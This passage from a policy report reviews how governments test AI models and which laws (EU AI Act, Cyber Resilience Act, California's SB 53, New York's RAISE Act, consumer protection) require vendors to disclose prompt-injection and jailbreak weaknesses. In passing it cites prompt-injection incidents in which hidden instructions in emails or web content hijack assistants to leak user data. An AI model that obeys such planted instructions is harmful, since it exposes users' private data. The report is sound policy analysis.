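In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch. Around the same time, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

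*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Even if the institute eventually gets each model, it may have too little time before launch for a test that takes weeks.

### The US centre's unpublished reviews

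CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluates models under voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had also been updated. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

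According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. These arrangements suit a centre studying whether a model could help build a weapon, but they provide much less evidence about whether the finished product would resist an attack sent by email.

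The centre has since changed its name to CAISSI. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Prompt injection could count as a cybersecurity risk, and the centre's staff helped write Gray Swan's competition paper, but the mandate doesn't mention consumers.

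In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The same story cites two unnamed former officials as saying that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

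NIST still lists the centre's guidance documents and its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which the centre completed after the model's release in June. But Americans are far more likely to use ChatGPT or Claude than GLM-5.2.

This lack of published detail limits how much readers can rely on a vendor's claims. For example, Anthropic could cite the centre's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, but readers can't look up the tests, the number of attempts or any reservations. It would help if vendors could cite a government evaluation only when the evaluator publishes at least a one-page summary. Similarly, CNAS's proposed process for jailbreaks would have officials authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk.

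The wider American testing scheme is no easier to inspect. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the June executive order provides for a voluntary government preview of models above a certain threshold, but the threshold is classified, so the public can't tell which models qualify. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but still hadn't published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

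### What the law requires

These are the main legal duties as of December 2026. Most deal with disasters or false statements, and none requires a vendor to publish an attack success rate for a consumer agent.

| Law | Vendors covered | Prompt injection in consumer products? | What the authority gets | What the public gets | What may be held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the Code's safety chapter | Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Mostly not | Risk framework, model reports, serious incidents | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets |
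| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | Yes, if a malicious attacker has exploited a flaw in a covered product | A warning within 24 hours, then fuller reports | Warnings to affected users | Authorities may delay passing on details for security reasons |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Only in a catastrophe | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | A risk framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation |
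| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Only in a catastrophe | Safety incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework | Similar to California |
| Consumer protection law | Any company selling to consumers | Yes, if a claim or omission misleads | Evidence for the claim, on demand | Nothing routinely | No set rules |

### The EU AI Act's gap

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for the products built on them, and prompt injection in a consumer assistant is mostly outside both.

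Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter covers models, not AI systems, although signatories should consider the software a model may be built into.

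The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms these rules address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. The list clearly covers a universal jailbreak that helps people make weapons and might cover a prompt injection that spread between millions of assistants, but it doesn't cover an email that steals one user's passport scan.

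The EU's AI Office now supervises assistants that run on their maker's own model, such as ChatGPT. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the law gives it sole responsibility for these systems. Since August 2, vendors have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and the office can act against banned practices, but neither concerns resistance to attack. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to manipulate a system, but only for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

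The AI Office gets much more information than the public. Signatories give it their unredacted risk framework within five business days of confirming it, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect what they send. They also submit a report on each model and must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it. They publish summaries only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details. Signing is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, but the Act also applies to companies that don't sign.

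Makers of general-purpose models must give certain information to companies that build on them, which could indirectly help consumers. The AI Office has opened a complaint channel for those companies, and an app developer that can't find out which safeguards come with a model's API might be able to use it. Members of the public have a separate complaint tool, and staff can report violations confidentially.

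### Does the Cyber Resilience Act reach AI browsers?

The Cyber Resilience Act is the closest thing Europe has to a reporting law for prompt injection. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. For a vulnerability, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or mitigation. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

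The Act covers AI browsers, because it lists browsers among its "important" products. It should also cover an assistant that people install as an app, along with any cloud processing that the assistant needs to work and that the vendor designed or is responsible for. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, since it applies to products and not to online services as such. A vendor could therefore have to report the hijacking of an assistant in its app but not of the same assistant on a web page.

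The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness that lets an attacker steal data with a hidden instruction. But the duty to report one applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. Brave's demonstration against Comet wouldn't have triggered the duty, and neither would the Copilot email flaw if, as Microsoft said, it affected no customers. The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot involved real attackers, but it happened before the duty took effect, and it is arguable whether the flaw was in a covered product.

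Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This requirement works well for prompt injection, because the vendor can advise users to disconnect an email account while it works on a partial fix. It is poorly suited to jailbreaks, since the attacker is usually the account's rightful user. If a hijacked assistant leaks personal data, Europe's data protection law may separately require the responsible company to notify the authorities within 72 hours.

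### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Readers may not learn what those evaluators found.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous behaviours. An agent that forwards tax documents falls far below that threshold. The law also doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a capable agent could run on one of these.

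SB 53's redaction rule is better designed than its scope. A developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a similar rule had applied to system cards, readers of Anthropic's June card would have known which omissions were made for commercial reasons.

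New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It differs from California's law mainly in setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creating an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is unlikely to produce more information about everyday prompt injection.

### Misleading security claims

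Consumer protection law covers every vendor, regardless of the size of its model. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims or omissions that would mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, and it expects companies to have evidence for objective claims before making them. In the EU, authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim. Britain's competition authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

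The FTC has used these powers in a security case before. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption for video calls while providing weaker protection. The settlement required Zoom to get an outside assessment of its security programme every two years, from an assessor subject to FTC approval. This is a sensible answer to Anderson's complaint, because Zoom paid for the assessments but couldn't simply pick the most lenient firm.

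An AI vendor that advertised an assistant as "immune to prompt injection" because it had passed a static test would take a similar risk. A claim of "increased resistance" would be much harder to challenge, since almost any improvement makes it true. Saying nothing is usually safer still, unless the omission makes the rest of the advertisement misleading. These laws do little to make vendors publish accurate figures, although they can penalize false ones.

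### Evaluators who need the vendor's permission

An evaluator may soften its findings to keep a vendor's cooperation, since a testing firm wants further contracts and a government institute wants access to future models. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. Anthropic has promised American evaluators its own technical staff and a large allocation of computing power, which will let them run more tests but also give them more to lose if Anthropic stops cooperating.

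Evaluators can test products already on sale without asking the vendor for access. The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where a government agency crashes cars and publishes the results. The agency buys the cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't send it specially strengthened ones. An AI institute could likewise open ordinary accounts and attack the assistant under its default settings. Brave found the flaw in Comet without a pre-release model. Such tests wouldn't show how the model performs without safeguards, and the vendor might ban the accounts unless it had promised a safe harbour.

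Nobody can buy an unreleased model, so evaluators need either the vendor's consent or legal power to test one. The AI Office has the legal power to demand documents and access to models for evaluation, and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can use this power to investigate systemic risks, but not every weakness in an email assistant is a breach of the Act.

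### Can regulators use what they receive?

A regulator may have the documents but lack the staff to understand them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The American centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Model cards run to hundreds of pages, and a vendor can replace a model before anyone has finished checking it.

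Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, which only recently held its first meeting, and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford.

Regulators also don't have to check every result. Suppose a vendor files results for 200 scenarios and misreports 20 of them. A regulator that picked 30 at random would have about a 97% chance of including at least one false result. To identify it, the regulator would have to compare the filing with the original logs or repeat each attack many times, but a small team could do this, especially if every vendor had to file in the same format.

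When vendors file results privately, other people who might act on them don't see them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, cite evidence from climate reporting that publication can change behaviour. When Britain required listed companies to disclose their emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Investors could compare companies' emissions in tonnes of carbon. Publishing attack success rates could put the same pressure on AI vendors only if the rates came from common tests.
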